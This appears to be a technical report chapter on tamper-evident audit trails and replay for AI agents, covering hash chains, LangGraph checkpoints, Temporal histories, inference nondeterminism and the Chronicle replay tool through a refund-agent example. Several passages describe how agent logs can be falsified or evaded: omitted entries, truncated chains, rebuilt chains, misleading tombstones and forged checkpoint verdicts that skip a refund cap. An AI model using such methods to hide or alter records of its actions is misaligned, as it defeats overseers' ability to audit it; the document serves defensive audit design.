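A chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent sent Dana a second email by a route that bypassed the recorder. Zhao and colleagues prove that the log alone can't show whether this happened. They compare two possible histories, one in which the agent sent a single email and one in which it sent two and left one out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result. Signatures, timestamps and copies held by other people don't help, because they protect only entries that exist. The shop needs a log written by another system, such as the mail gateway, and has to check each log against the other. Emails that appear only in the gateway's log are missing from the trail, and emails that appear only in the trail may never have gone out.

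If the log of approvals is complete, the comparison can refute the claim that every email followed the rule by finding one that clearly broke it. Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor needs evidence that no email bypassed the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could prove to outsiders that a gateway is running unmodified software, which would make the gateway harder to bypass, but they leave this to future work.

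*A cut-off end* also leaves the chain valid. If someone deletes C and everything after it, A and B still match. Sharif's draft treats a session without a closing record as "orphaned" and recommends that monitoring software add one marked as crash recovery, so a deliberate cut could be recorded as a crash. If the shop signs its records, an intruder without the key can't forge a normal ending, but the cut can still look like a crash. External timestamps help little because the draft stores each timestamp token inside its record, and the intruder deletes both together. A copy of the latest hash and the number of records does help if the intruder can't reach it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps these two values in a separate file on the same machine. That file exposes a cut only while it remains intact, and an intruder who controls the machine can alter it along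 with the records.

An entry that is false when it is written passes every check, because the hash chain protects whatever the harness wrote. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness called aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A careful reader may not notice an omission either. A model acting as examiner judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 honest records to be unfaithful.

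A signature on a false entry shows which key signed it, so the key's owner can't easily disown it later. A timestamp shows that the entry existed by a certain time, and a safely held copy preserves it. None of these reveals that the entry is false, but a log kept by a second writer can. Dai and colleagues tested this with their own log of model traffic and tool activity. They altered 66 records and compared each with the second log, under rules they had fixed before any of the runs. The comparison exposed 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

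The last gap is that whoever controls the whole log can rebuild the chain from the beginning. They can change A, recompute the hash in B, then the one in C, and so on to the end. A program can do this in moments, and the new chain will be valid. Signatures stop an intruder who lacks the key, but a shop that holds the key can sign everything again.

The Agent Audit Trail draft contradicts itself about signing keys. It recommends that a separate recorder sign records with its own key, but it tells verifiers to check every signature against the agent's key. A verifier following the draft would therefore reject the records signed by the separate recorder, whose signatures are the most trustworthy.

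External timestamps work well against rebuilding because the authority sets the date, so a shop that rebuilds its chain a month later can't get tokens dated the day of the refund. But the token field is optional, so the shop could omit the tokens, and the auditor has to know in advance that the shop uses them. The draft also doesn't specify which bytes the authority should stamp. They can't be the entire record, because the record contains the token.

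The simplest defence is to give someone else a copy of the session hash. If an auditor received it on the day of the refund, a chain rebuilt with a different version of A would give a different hash. Sharif recommends keeping a searchable store for daily work and an append-only store run by someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing the two every hour or day. This would not detect changes made before the first copy is sent to the separate store.

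Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten that interval by publishing one combined hash for each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain. At one event per second, the exposed period is 100 seconds. They also tested forks, in which a log's owner keeps two versions with the same beginning and shows each to a different reader. The hash chain alone detected none of the ten forks, because each version was valid, while the published hashes exposed all ten. They think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a shop's internal audits. A blockchain is worth using mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on who would hold the evidence.

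### Deleting a record without breaking the chain

Organisations sometimes have to delete personal data, for example when a customer invokes the right to erasure, but deleting a record would break the chain. The draft instead replaces the record with a *tombstone*, which keeps its identifier, time and links but drops its content. Suppose Dana asks the shop to erase record A. The tombstone's hash differs from A's, so it no longer matches the value in record B. The shop therefore stores A's original hash in the tombstone, and the verifier compares that hash with the value in B. Sharif's step-by-step verification procedure doesn't include this exception, so software that followed it literally would report every lawful deletion as tampering.

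The mechanism also lets a dishonest operator remove evidence. The original hash of A is already in B, where anyone can copy it, so an employee could replace the escalation with a tombstone that gives a privacy request as the reason, and the chain would still pass verification. The tombstone shows that a record was deleted and what type it was. But no other record contains a hash of the tombstone itself, so someone could later change the reason or the deletion date unnoticed.

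A tombstone also has the outcome `success`, whatever the original outcome was, so an erased denial would appear in a search for successful actions. The tombstone keeps the original signature, but nobody can verify that signature without the deleted text. The shop could close most of these gaps by recording each deletion in a separate chained log, along with the request behind it and the name of the person who approved it.

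### What it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of tamper evidence by adding one layer at a time to a simple log. They recorded 10,000 synthetic agent events on an Apple computer and repeated this 30 times.

| Layers | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured record in a compact binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
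| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| + batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| + signed message for a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) per event, which is about 27 µs more than a plain log. The paper's summary mistakenly describes the 48 µs total as added time. Nearly all the extra storage comes from the richer record rather than the chain. The slowest 1% of events take much longer because the software seals a batch at every hundredth event. On 38 events from real runs of a programming agent, the full system added about 14 µs to a median time of 2.4 µs.

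Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Both figures are projections based on measured usage and assumed prices.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports similar results with different software. Across 20,000 operations, the hash-chained records took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 µs, depending on the type of operation, and averaged 524 bytes. These figures cover only simple checks, and a check that calls a language model takes far longer.

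Sharif gives higher estimates for the draft's own format: about 0.1 ms to put a record into canonical form, 0.01 ms to hash it and 1 to 2 ms to sign it. Sharif attributes these to benchmarks on ordinary hardware but doesn't describe the tests. An external timestamp takes 50 to 200 ms. At those rates, signing the refund email's eight records would take about 16 ms, and timestamping each one separately would take 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. By comparison, the run waited seven minutes for Okafor. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 GB of storage a year, not including the emails, order data and model outputs, which the draft keeps out of the trail.

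### Hashes in place of content

To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. The record of a response contains a hash of the response, and the optional field for the model's reasoning also contains a hash. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by contrast, asks developers to log the content itself.

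A reviewer who has only the hashes can't read the email that promised $1,875. They also can't rerun the refund cap check, which needs the amount, or do a full replay, which needs the recorded outputs.

The records can still contain some readable details. In Sharif's example, the £500 appears in a field meant for the estimated cost of the action. When a person overrides the agent, an optional field can describe the action the agent would have taken, which might preserve the $1,875. The draft doesn't specify how much detail that field may contain, given the ban on raw outputs.

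Hashes also give weak protection to short, predictable content. Someone who knows the format of the refund call and the order number could hash every amount from one cent to $2,000 and see which one matches. That is 200,000 attempts, or about 22 seconds at the speeds given in the draft. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, because nobody can test guesses against them without the secret key. They keep any text that reviewers will need in a separate store, either encrypted or with restricted access.

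Sharif also allows a separate store, linked to the trail by record identifiers, but mentions it only as an option for debugging, whereas the refund email requires it. The store should keep the exact bytes that the harness hashed, because the draft doesn't fix a format for tool arguments, and a copy with different spacing would produce a different hash. An investigator could then read the $1,875 draft, compute its hash, and confirm that it is the text the trail refers to.

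Bindschaedler and colleagues use the same division and encrypt each event's content with its own key. The shop could give an auditor the keys to the three events of the refund email and keep a thousand other customers' events encrypted. If the shop loses the stored content and has no other copy, the trail still proves that an email with a particular hash existed, but it can't show what the email said.

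## LangGraph checkpoints and what saved state can restore

A tamper-evident record shows what happened in a run, but it can't restart one. If the server running the agent had crashed during the seven minutes the refund email waited for Okafor, the shop would have needed the agent's unfinished work to continue. LangGraph, an agent-building framework from the company LangChain, saves that work in *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's working state at particular moments. A series of checkpoints is ordered and dated like an audit trail, but it is designed to let a run continue and leaves out several things that an investigator needs.

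### An agent as a graph of steps

In LangGraph, a developer writes an agent as a graph. Each *node* is a function that does one step, and each *edge* leads to the next node. A *conditional edge* chooses the next node based on the state, a set of named values that every node can read and update. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practitioners, suggests giving a step its own node if the step would be useful in an audit log.

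The refund agent could have six nodes. *Look up* reads order 1875, *draft* calls the model, *check* applies the recipient rule and the refund cap, *review* gets a person's input, *pay* makes the refund, and *send* emails the customer. A conditional edge after *check* leads to *review* if the cap escalates the refund, and to *pay* if both rules allow it. *Review* leads back to *check*, so the rules also apply to Okafor's corrected amount.

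Nodes run in rounds called *super-steps*. Several nodes can run in parallel in one round, but the refund graph has only one node in each. A component called a *checkpointer* saves the state after every round. LangChain's *Checkpointers* includes an example with two nodes, which leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. By the same count, the refund run leaves nine, because *check* runs twice. The checkpoint at which the run waits for Okafor would look like this:

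| Field | Contents in the refund run |
|---|---|
| `values` | Dana's request, price 42.00, draft email, amount 1875.00, verdict "escalate" |
| `next` | *Review* |
| `config` | Identifiers of the thread and the checkpoint |
| `metadata` | Source `loop` (an ordinary step), the values that *check* wrote, step 3 |
| `created_at` | 14:02:22 |
| `parent_config` | Identifier of the checkpoint after *draft* |
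| `tasks` | *Review*, with the question waiting for an answer |

Checkpoints with the same thread identifier form a *thread*, which can contain several runs. If Dana writes again next week and the shop reuses the identifier, a new run starts at *look up* with the old values still in the state. An investigator therefore has to work out which checkpoints in a thread belong to which run.

### When LangGraph saves

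A developer can choose between three durability settings. Suppose the server crashes at 14:09:44, after *pay* has finished and before *send* has emailed Dana. In the Python version, the settings have these effects:

| Setting | When LangGraph saves | What happens after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run finishes, fails or pauses | The latest checkpoint is the pause. Okafor sees the $1,875 request again, and a second approval leads to a second payment |
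| `async` | While the next step runs | Usually only *send* runs again. If the crash prevented LangGraph from saving the checkpoint after *pay*, *pay* runs again too |
| `sync` | Before the next step starts | Only *send* runs again |

With `sync`, the checkpoint before *pay* also works as a pre-execution record, since it contains the approved amount and names *pay* as the next node. In the JavaScript version, later steps can start before LangGraph has finished saving, even with `sync`, according to the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers*. A shop using that version must write its own record if it needs one guaranteed before every payment.

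LangChain also warns in its JavaScript documentation that a crash before the first checkpoint leaves a thread that looks as if it never started. It recommends recording the request elsewhere before starting the agent. In the refund example, the mail gateway's entry for Dana's message is already such a record.

No setting helps with a crash inside *pay*. If the bank transfer goes through and the server crashes before the node returns its receipt, the latest checkpoint still lists *pay* as the next node, and recovery runs it again. LangChain's *Durable execution* advises developers to wrap each payment, file write or similar operation in a *task*, whose saved result LangGraph can reuse. But LangGraph repeats a task that started and didn't finish, so the payment still needs an idempotency key. A node before *pay* should create the key so that it is already in the checkpoint.

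### Pausing for approval

Which nodes run again depends on how the shop continues the thread.

| What happens | Nodes that run |
|---|---|
| Okafor answers the pause | *Review*, from its first line, and then the nodes after it |
| The shop recovers from a crash | Nodes that the latest checkpoint shows as unfinished, and then the nodes after them |
| Someone resumes from an earlier checkpoint | Every node after that checkpoint |
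| Dana sends a new message to the same thread | The whole graph, from *look up* |

*review* pauses by calling a function named `interrupt`. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the function stops the node by raising an exception, the signal programs normally use for errors. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state and waits indefinitely. When Okafor answers, LangGraph starts *review* again from the top. This time, `interrupt` returns her answer and the node continues.

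Any code in *review* before the pause therefore runs twice. Suppose the node begins by emailing Dana, "We are looking into your refund." She gets it at 14:02:22, when the node starts, and again at 14:09:40, when Okafor answers. If Okafor types an invalid amount and the node asks her again, Dana gets a third copy after the next answer. LangChain recommends putting such an email after the pause or in a separate node. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that splitting a node for this reason "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets that flag when it retries a node.

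Audit entries have the same problem. LangChain warns against writing one before the pause, because every resumption would add a duplicate. Its recommended code writes the entry after the pause, but only if the reviewer approves. A shop that copied this code would have no entry for a refund request that Okafor rejected or never answered. The shop could instead record the request in a separate node before *review* and record every answer in *review*.

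Some coding mistakes can cause a run to skip an approval or apply it to the wrong action. If the shop puts the pause inside a catch-all error handler, the handler catches the exception that triggers the pause, and *review* continues without approval. A node that pauses for two answers can also go wrong, because LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order. Suppose *review* pauses for approval of the refund only if the amount is above the cap, and then pauses for approval of the email. While Okafor is considering the refund, a colleague raises the cap to $2,000. When she approves the refund, *review* starts again, skips the refund pause, and applies her "approve" to an email she hasn't seen.

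The state can also misrepresent an edited email. In one of LangChain's examples, an email tool pauses, accepts the reviewer's changes to the recipient, subject or text, and then returns a short message such as "Email sent to alice@example.com". The model's original tool call stays in the conversation. If the shop used this tool, the state would contain a call to send "We have refunded $1,875", followed by a confirmation, although Dana's email said $42. An investigator, or the model at its next step, could easily misread this. The tool should return the full text that it sent. It should also save the reviewer's name, because the checkpoint has no standard field for it.

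### Branching with a different amount

LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes how to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, with or without changes to the state. Nodes before the checkpoint keep their saved results, while those after it run live, including any model calls, payments and pauses for approval, and may produce different results. LangChain calls this "replay" when the state is unchanged, but it is a live rerun from the checkpoint rather than a full replay of the original run.

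The difference can cost money. Suppose that the next day a developer wants to know whether the cap would have allowed a correct proposal without a review. They go back to the checkpoint after *draft*, change the amount from 1875.00 to 42.00, and let the run continue. *Check* allows $42, so the conditional edge leads straight to *pay*. This answers the developer's question, but the shop also pays Dana a second $42, unless the payment system recognises an idempotency key in the saved state. *Send* then emails the old draft, which still says "We have refunded $1,875", because the developer changed only the amount.

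The branch leaves the original checkpoints intact. LangGraph adds a new checkpoint with the source `update` and links it to the one the developer started from. But anyone who asks for the thread's latest state now gets the result of the test. To find the real refund, an investigator has to locate the last checkpoint of the original run and follow its parent links back.

A developer can also attribute an update to a particular node, and LangGraph then continues as if that node had run. Someone could enter the verdict "allow" for the $1,875 refund and attribute it to *check*. The graph would then run *pay* without applying the cap, and the checkpoint would name *check* as the origin of the verdict. Only the checkpoint's source, `update`, would show that the verdict came from outside the run.

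A developer can't always branch from between two steps. If the shop puts *pay* and *send* in a smaller graph inside one node, LangGraph by default treats that smaller graph as a single step. A developer who wants to test a new version of the email then has to run the payment again too.

### Temporal's event history

Temporal, a platform for long-running software processes, restores a run differently, by rerunning its code and reusing recorded results. The developer writes the overall procedure as a *workflow* and puts each operation that depends on the outside world, such as a model call or a payment, into an *activity*. Temporal records the start and result of each activity in an *event history*. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, if the machine running a workflow crashes, another machine runs the workflow code from the beginning with the original input.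 When the code requests an activity that has already finished, Temporal returns the recorded result instead of running the activity again. Once the code passes the point of the crash, activities run live.

If the refund run crashed after Temporal had recorded the payment, the workflow code would replay fully up to the crash, using recorded results for the order lookup, the draft, the checks and the payment, and then send the email. LangGraph loads the results of finished nodes without rerunning them. Temporal's history also shows the crash, because Temporal records a timeout if the interrupted piece of workflow code doesn't finish within a set time, 10 seconds by default.

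The method works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order on replay. Temporal compares the requests with the history and stops the replay if they differ. In its example, a workflow waits four hours before producing a report if a random number is 50 or more. The number is 84 in the original run, so the history contains a timer. In the replay the number is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the report immediately, which causes an error. By default, Temporal keeps retrying instead of ending the workflow, and developers can fix the code in the meantime.

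The comparison can reveal a change to the workflow code since the run, if the change affects the workflow's requests. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* describes a test that checks the current code this way against the histories of earlier executions. A LangGraph checkpoint contains the name of the next node, and LangGraph runs whatever code now has that name.

Temporal's event history also has gaps. It doesn't record calculations made in the workflow code. If the shop compared $1,875 with the cap there, the history would show a request for a review but not the result of the comparison, so the shop should put the check in an activity, where Temporal records the result. A crash after the bank transfer but before Temporal records it causes the same problem as in LangGraph, because Temporal has no result to reuse and a retry may repeat the transfer.

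A team can use LangGraph and Temporal together. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs each node either as an activity or inside the workflow. Temporal then handles recovery, so the LangGraph checkpoints can stay in memory. An investigator who looked only for saved checkpoints might find none, even though Temporal's event history had survived.

### What a checkpoint does not restore

Both systems restore the agent's state but change nothing outside it. If the shop goes back to a checkpoint from 14:02, Dana still has the email and the $42. To get the money back, the shop has to make or request another payment, which is a new consequential action and needs its own record.

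Restoring a checkpoint doesn't restore the order database either. The checkpoint holds the values that *look up* read at 14:02:09, but any later node that queries the database gets today's values, which show the order as refunded. A branch can therefore mix yesterday's data with today's, which makes its outcome poor evidence of what the agent would have done yesterday. A safer test needs a copy of the database from that time and simulated payment and mail systems.

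The same mismatch can arise during a long pause. If a colleague refunds the order by hand, the agent's state still shows the refund as unpaid, so a node between *review* and *pay* should read the order again.

Checkpoints can also leave out information that affected the agent's decision, such as the shortened version of a conversation that the model received. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so an agent may drop older messages or replace them with a summary. If *draft* does this just before calling the model and saves only the reply, the checkpoint contains the full conversation but not the text the model received. An investigator might see the $42.00 price in the state and conclude that the model had failed to use it, when the node had cut it out. If *draft* instead replaces the stored messages with the summary, only earlier checkpoints show what it removed. The shop therefore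 needs to record the exact text it sent to the model and the messages used to produce any summary.

Checkpoints also leave out long-term memory, such as user preferences and facts, which LangChain says agents carry between threads in a separate *store*. Suppose *draft* had read a false note saved by an earlier run, "The number in the customer's request is the refund amount". The note would explain the $1,875, but it wouldn't be in the checkpoint unless *draft* had copied it there. Even then, the copy wouldn't show which run had written the note or why. The note may also be deleted from the store. LangChain's *How to add TTLs to your application* explains how to delete stored items automatically, after seven days in its example. A branch run after the deletion wouldn't have the note and might not repeat the mistake. For each memory the agent uses, the trail should include its text, the run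 that wrote it, and the message or document that run relied on.

The standard fields don't include the versions of the node's code, the tools or the model. A run that resumes after a pause uses the versions and the policy in place when it resumes. Suppose the shop raises the cap to $2,000 while the refund waits, and Okafor approves the original draft without noticing the amount. *Check* then applies the new cap and allows the $1,875 it escalated seven minutes earlier. The state alone would then show opposite verdicts for the same amount.

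Credentials can also change during a pause. The shop may have revoked or extended the agent's access to the payment system, and the checkpoint has no standard field for the account the agent used. The shop should record the account's name and permissions but keep passwords and keys out of the state, especially because encrypting saved state is optional.

### Checkpoints as evidence

Even a checkpoint with all this information would be weak evidence if the shop could change or delete it unnoticed. LangChain requires every checkpointer to include a function that deletes a whole thread. Optional functions delete the checkpoints of particular runs or prune older history.

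Threads don't expire by default, but an operator can set a time limit. With the `delete` setting, LangChain's software removes the entire thread when the limit passes, even if the thread has been active recently. The limit in LangChain's example is 30 days, so if a customer disputed a refund on day 40, the shop would have no checkpoints left. The `keep_latest` setting keeps only the latest checkpoint. If the refund agent's state contains only the current amount and text, that checkpoint shows the correct $42 refund but not the $1,875 the agent had proposed earlier.

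Ordinary maintenance can also alter a checkpoint. By default, each checkpoint contains the full state, which takes up a lot of space in long conversations. LangGraph therefore has an option, still in beta, that stores only the changes to selected parts of the state. To reconstruct those parts, LangGraph works back through earlier checkpoints to the last full copy. Deleting earlier checkpoints can break this sequence, and one method LangChain suggests to prevent that is to rewrite the remaining checkpoint with a full copy first. If a faulty checkpointer fails to retrieve an earlier checkpoint, the affected part of the state comes back empty without an error. An investigator could then mistake a missing conversation for one that never took place.

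Checkpoints in a thread are linked by identifiers, not hashes. LangChain's recommended database layout has no column for a hash or signature. Unless the shop encrypts the state, someone with access to the database could change "escalate" to "allow" in an old checkpoint, and all the parent links would still match.

Pearson and colleagues list auditability among the reasons to use LangGraph, but they say developers have to design a record that others can reconstruct themselves. In their policy-review example, the agent writes a structured decision record after the reviewer responds. The refund agent could add an entry to a separate append-only store at every step, recording the checkpoint's identifier and a hash of its contents. If the shop later pruned the checkpoint, the entry would still show that it had existed.

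## Replaying finished runs in Chronicle and AppWorld

After the refund run, the shop may want to know why the agent proposed $1,875 and whether a code change would have prevented it. The simplest test is to rerun the agent live, but it may well take different steps the second time. Chronicle avoids this problem by reusing recorded model and tool outputs. Replays from a record can still go wrong, and a study of AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, measured how often replays match the original runs.

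### Why a live rerun takes a different path

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and software then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which z is a token's score and T is a setting called the temperature:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

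Suppose the refund agent is about to write the amount and the only candidates are "42", with a score of 2, and "1875", with a score of 1. The agent writes "42" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which removes this source of randomness.

Some models don't support a temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family has no temperature control. The OpenRouter gateway nevertheless accepted requests for temperature 0 without applying it. A trail may therefore record "temperature 0" when the model never used that setting.

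Outputs can also vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes between identical requests. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Dana's request could therefore produce slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token.

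To measure the effect, the lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times in 2025 and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the test, adds that the model was Qwen3-235B and that the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. A short tool call might end before the answers diverge, but a long run has many chances to diverge.

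Hardware has a similar effect, and a hosted service may send successive requests to different processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the models always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

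Some apparent hardware effects come from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date changed the comparison between processors for up to 37.6% of prompts. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a model gave identical outputs across several runs once the date stayed fixed. The prompt in the shop's trail should therefore include any text a template added.

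The outside world changes too, and order 1875 now shows as refunded. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another tool for recording agents, calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment" because hosted models drift.

### What deterministic inference fixes

*Deterministic inference* means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. After the change, 1,000 runs on the same input all gave the same answer, whereas before they had given 80 different ones.

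This removes the effect of other customers' requests, but a different processor or software version can still change the result. Cooper and colleagues built routines that gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia processors. The routines cover the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and ordinary code runs the rest. At temperatures above 0, the software also has to reuse the same random numbers. Even then, small numerical differences can alter the text, mainly where a token's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

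Deterministic inference also doesn't help with a run that didn't use it. If the refund agent ran in ordinary mode, a later deterministic rerun would give a repeatable answer, but that answer might differ from the original. And deterministic inference doesn't restore the earlier order database, the original date in the prompt or a withdrawn model.

Speed has been the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed determinism cut the server's output by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. Newer methods are much faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured existing deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and its own method at 1.04 to 1.17 times. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and adds 5.4% to 6.9% overhead.

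A company that rents a hosted model can't install any of these methods itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with identical seeds (starting points for the random numbers) to a hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but a customer would also find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

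### How closely whole runs agree

A different token matters to an investigator only if it changes what the agent does. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) presents DFAH, a framework for measuring this. It distinguishes a live rerun from a *controlled replay*. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a difference can come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the experimenter freezes the data or sets rules for how the tools respond, so only the agent's behaviour can vary. For the refund, the shop would restore a copy of the order database in which order 1875 is still unpaid. Recorded tool responses may not be enough, because the agent may make a call it didn't make the first time, and the experiment needs a rule for such calls.

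Unlike a full replay, a controlled replay in this sense still calls the model afresh.

Khatchadourian applied the framework to 2,957 stored executions of two invented financial tasks, assessing suspicious transactions and dealing with faulty data. Each task had up to 50 cases, and each case had three or eight trials. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of the faulty-data cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

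In one data case, a trade had a negative price, and all three trials ended with the agent deciding to quarantine the record. The agent also called a tool that refers the problem to a person, but only in the first trial. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference.

With another model, the opposite also happened in three transaction cases, where every trial used the same sequence of tools but the decisions differed. Comparing tool sequences therefore can't replace comparing decisions, or vice versa.

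The number of trials also affects the figures. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent trials all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. With eight trials, the probability falls to 43%. A percentage of unanimous cases is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials.

In these stored runs, the software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read one, and it didn't record these substitutions. Some of the apparent agreement may come from them. The logs for Anthropic's models also listed a temperature of 0 that the software had never sent.

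A follow-up used newer models and fuller records. On July 23, 2026, Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran each of 100 cases three times on two models. The tools gave fixed responses to fixed inputs. This table shows the average share of the three runs that matched the most common result:

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
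| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The lowest possible score is 33%, when all three runs differ, so 45% is close to the bottom. Some of the differences were harmless, such as the wording of a note to a colleague. Others changed what the agent learned. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes and found nothing in one run, but in the other two it used a different search term and found a summary of 50 similar cases. It made the same decision and called the same tools in all three runs.

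Agreement between records also doesn't show that the records are complete. In a separate test with smaller models, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, or every call, from the records of 48 executions, and the agreement scores stayed perfect. Comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

### Recording and replaying with Chronicle

Chronicle records a run at its *boundaries*, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which step comes next. Chawla and Koul chose these points because a rerun can diverge there. A developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Each time the run passes a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated passes, so the first two calls to the model are `agent[1]` and `agent[2]`.

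A full replay takes the output at every boundary from these records, while a cut-point replay runs some boundaries live.

In Chawla and Koul's trade incident, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares. The agent treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The fix is a cap on the value of an order. The test works like this:

| Boundary | Original run | Cut-point test |
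|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | The model asks to sell 1,000 shares | Chronicle returns the recorded request |
| `place_order[1]` | The tool sells them | The new tool runs and the cap blocks the order |
| `agent[2]` | The model responds to the result | The step runs live |

The faulty request comes from the record, so the test doesn't depend on the model repeating the mistake. The developer adds an assertion, a line that checks whether the cap blocked the order. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. It still passes if someone rewords the new tool's messages.

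Chawla and Koul compared this with a test that takes every output from the record, including the tool's. That test fails whether or not the tool has a cap, because it uses the recorded sale instead of running the tool.

A live boundary does real work. If `place_order[1]` were connected to a real broker, running the test on the old tool would sell another 1,000 shares, so Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox, a test copy with no outside effects. Their plan also keeps the second model call live. With a real model, that call would cost money and its reply could vary. A developer can use the recorded reply instead, but it followed a completed sale and may make no sense after a blocked one.

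### The call-count check and its gaps

New code may pass a boundary more or fewer times than the original run. Suppose the refund agent looked up the order once, and a developer adds a second lookup. Chronicle has no saved output for `look_up[2]`, so it stops with an error. It also raises an error if the new code drops a call that the record contains. The developer then has to record a new run.

The check counts calls by name, so it misses changes in their order. If new code sent Dana's email before making the refund, the counts would still match at one payment and one email. Chawla and Koul suggest a fingerprint of the sequence to catch this, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

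Matching the content of each request is stricter. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for reconstructing the recorded part of a run:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
2. The agent's own code always does the same thing when it has the same state and inputs.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
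4. The software returns a recorded result only after checking the position and content of the request.

The model itself doesn't have to be deterministic under these conditions, because its responses come from the record.

The third condition is easy to break by accident. If a developer forgets to mark a call to the clock, the call runs live during the replay, and Chronicle doesn't detect it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with a strict mode for finding such mistakes. Code that reads the clock passes the system's ordinary replay but fails the strict one, which identifies the event responsible.

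Chronicle has other gaps that would affect the refund agent. It can't yet record parallel tool calls. It also can't reproduce a recorded error at a boundary whose results come from the record, so a payment timeout, one of the harder events to handle correctly, is difficult to replay.

### What the six incidents showed

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents. The incidents are the bad trade, the refund based on an order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account, and the deletion of a production file. Each agent calls the model, then a tool, then the model again. In these tests, fixed code simulated the language model.

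As expected, the cut-point tests for all six incidents failed with the faulty tool and passed with the corrected tool and with harmless edits. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and assertions together, so this shows that the method works as designed but not how many faults it would find in other software.

Full replay produced the same run in all 20 repetitions and never called a model. The models were simulated, so little could have varied. A full replay would also take a real model's outputs from the record, so variation in the model shouldn't affect it. It is unclear whether developers of larger agents would manage to mark every boundary, since the six agents had only 18 boundaries in total and no loops or retries.

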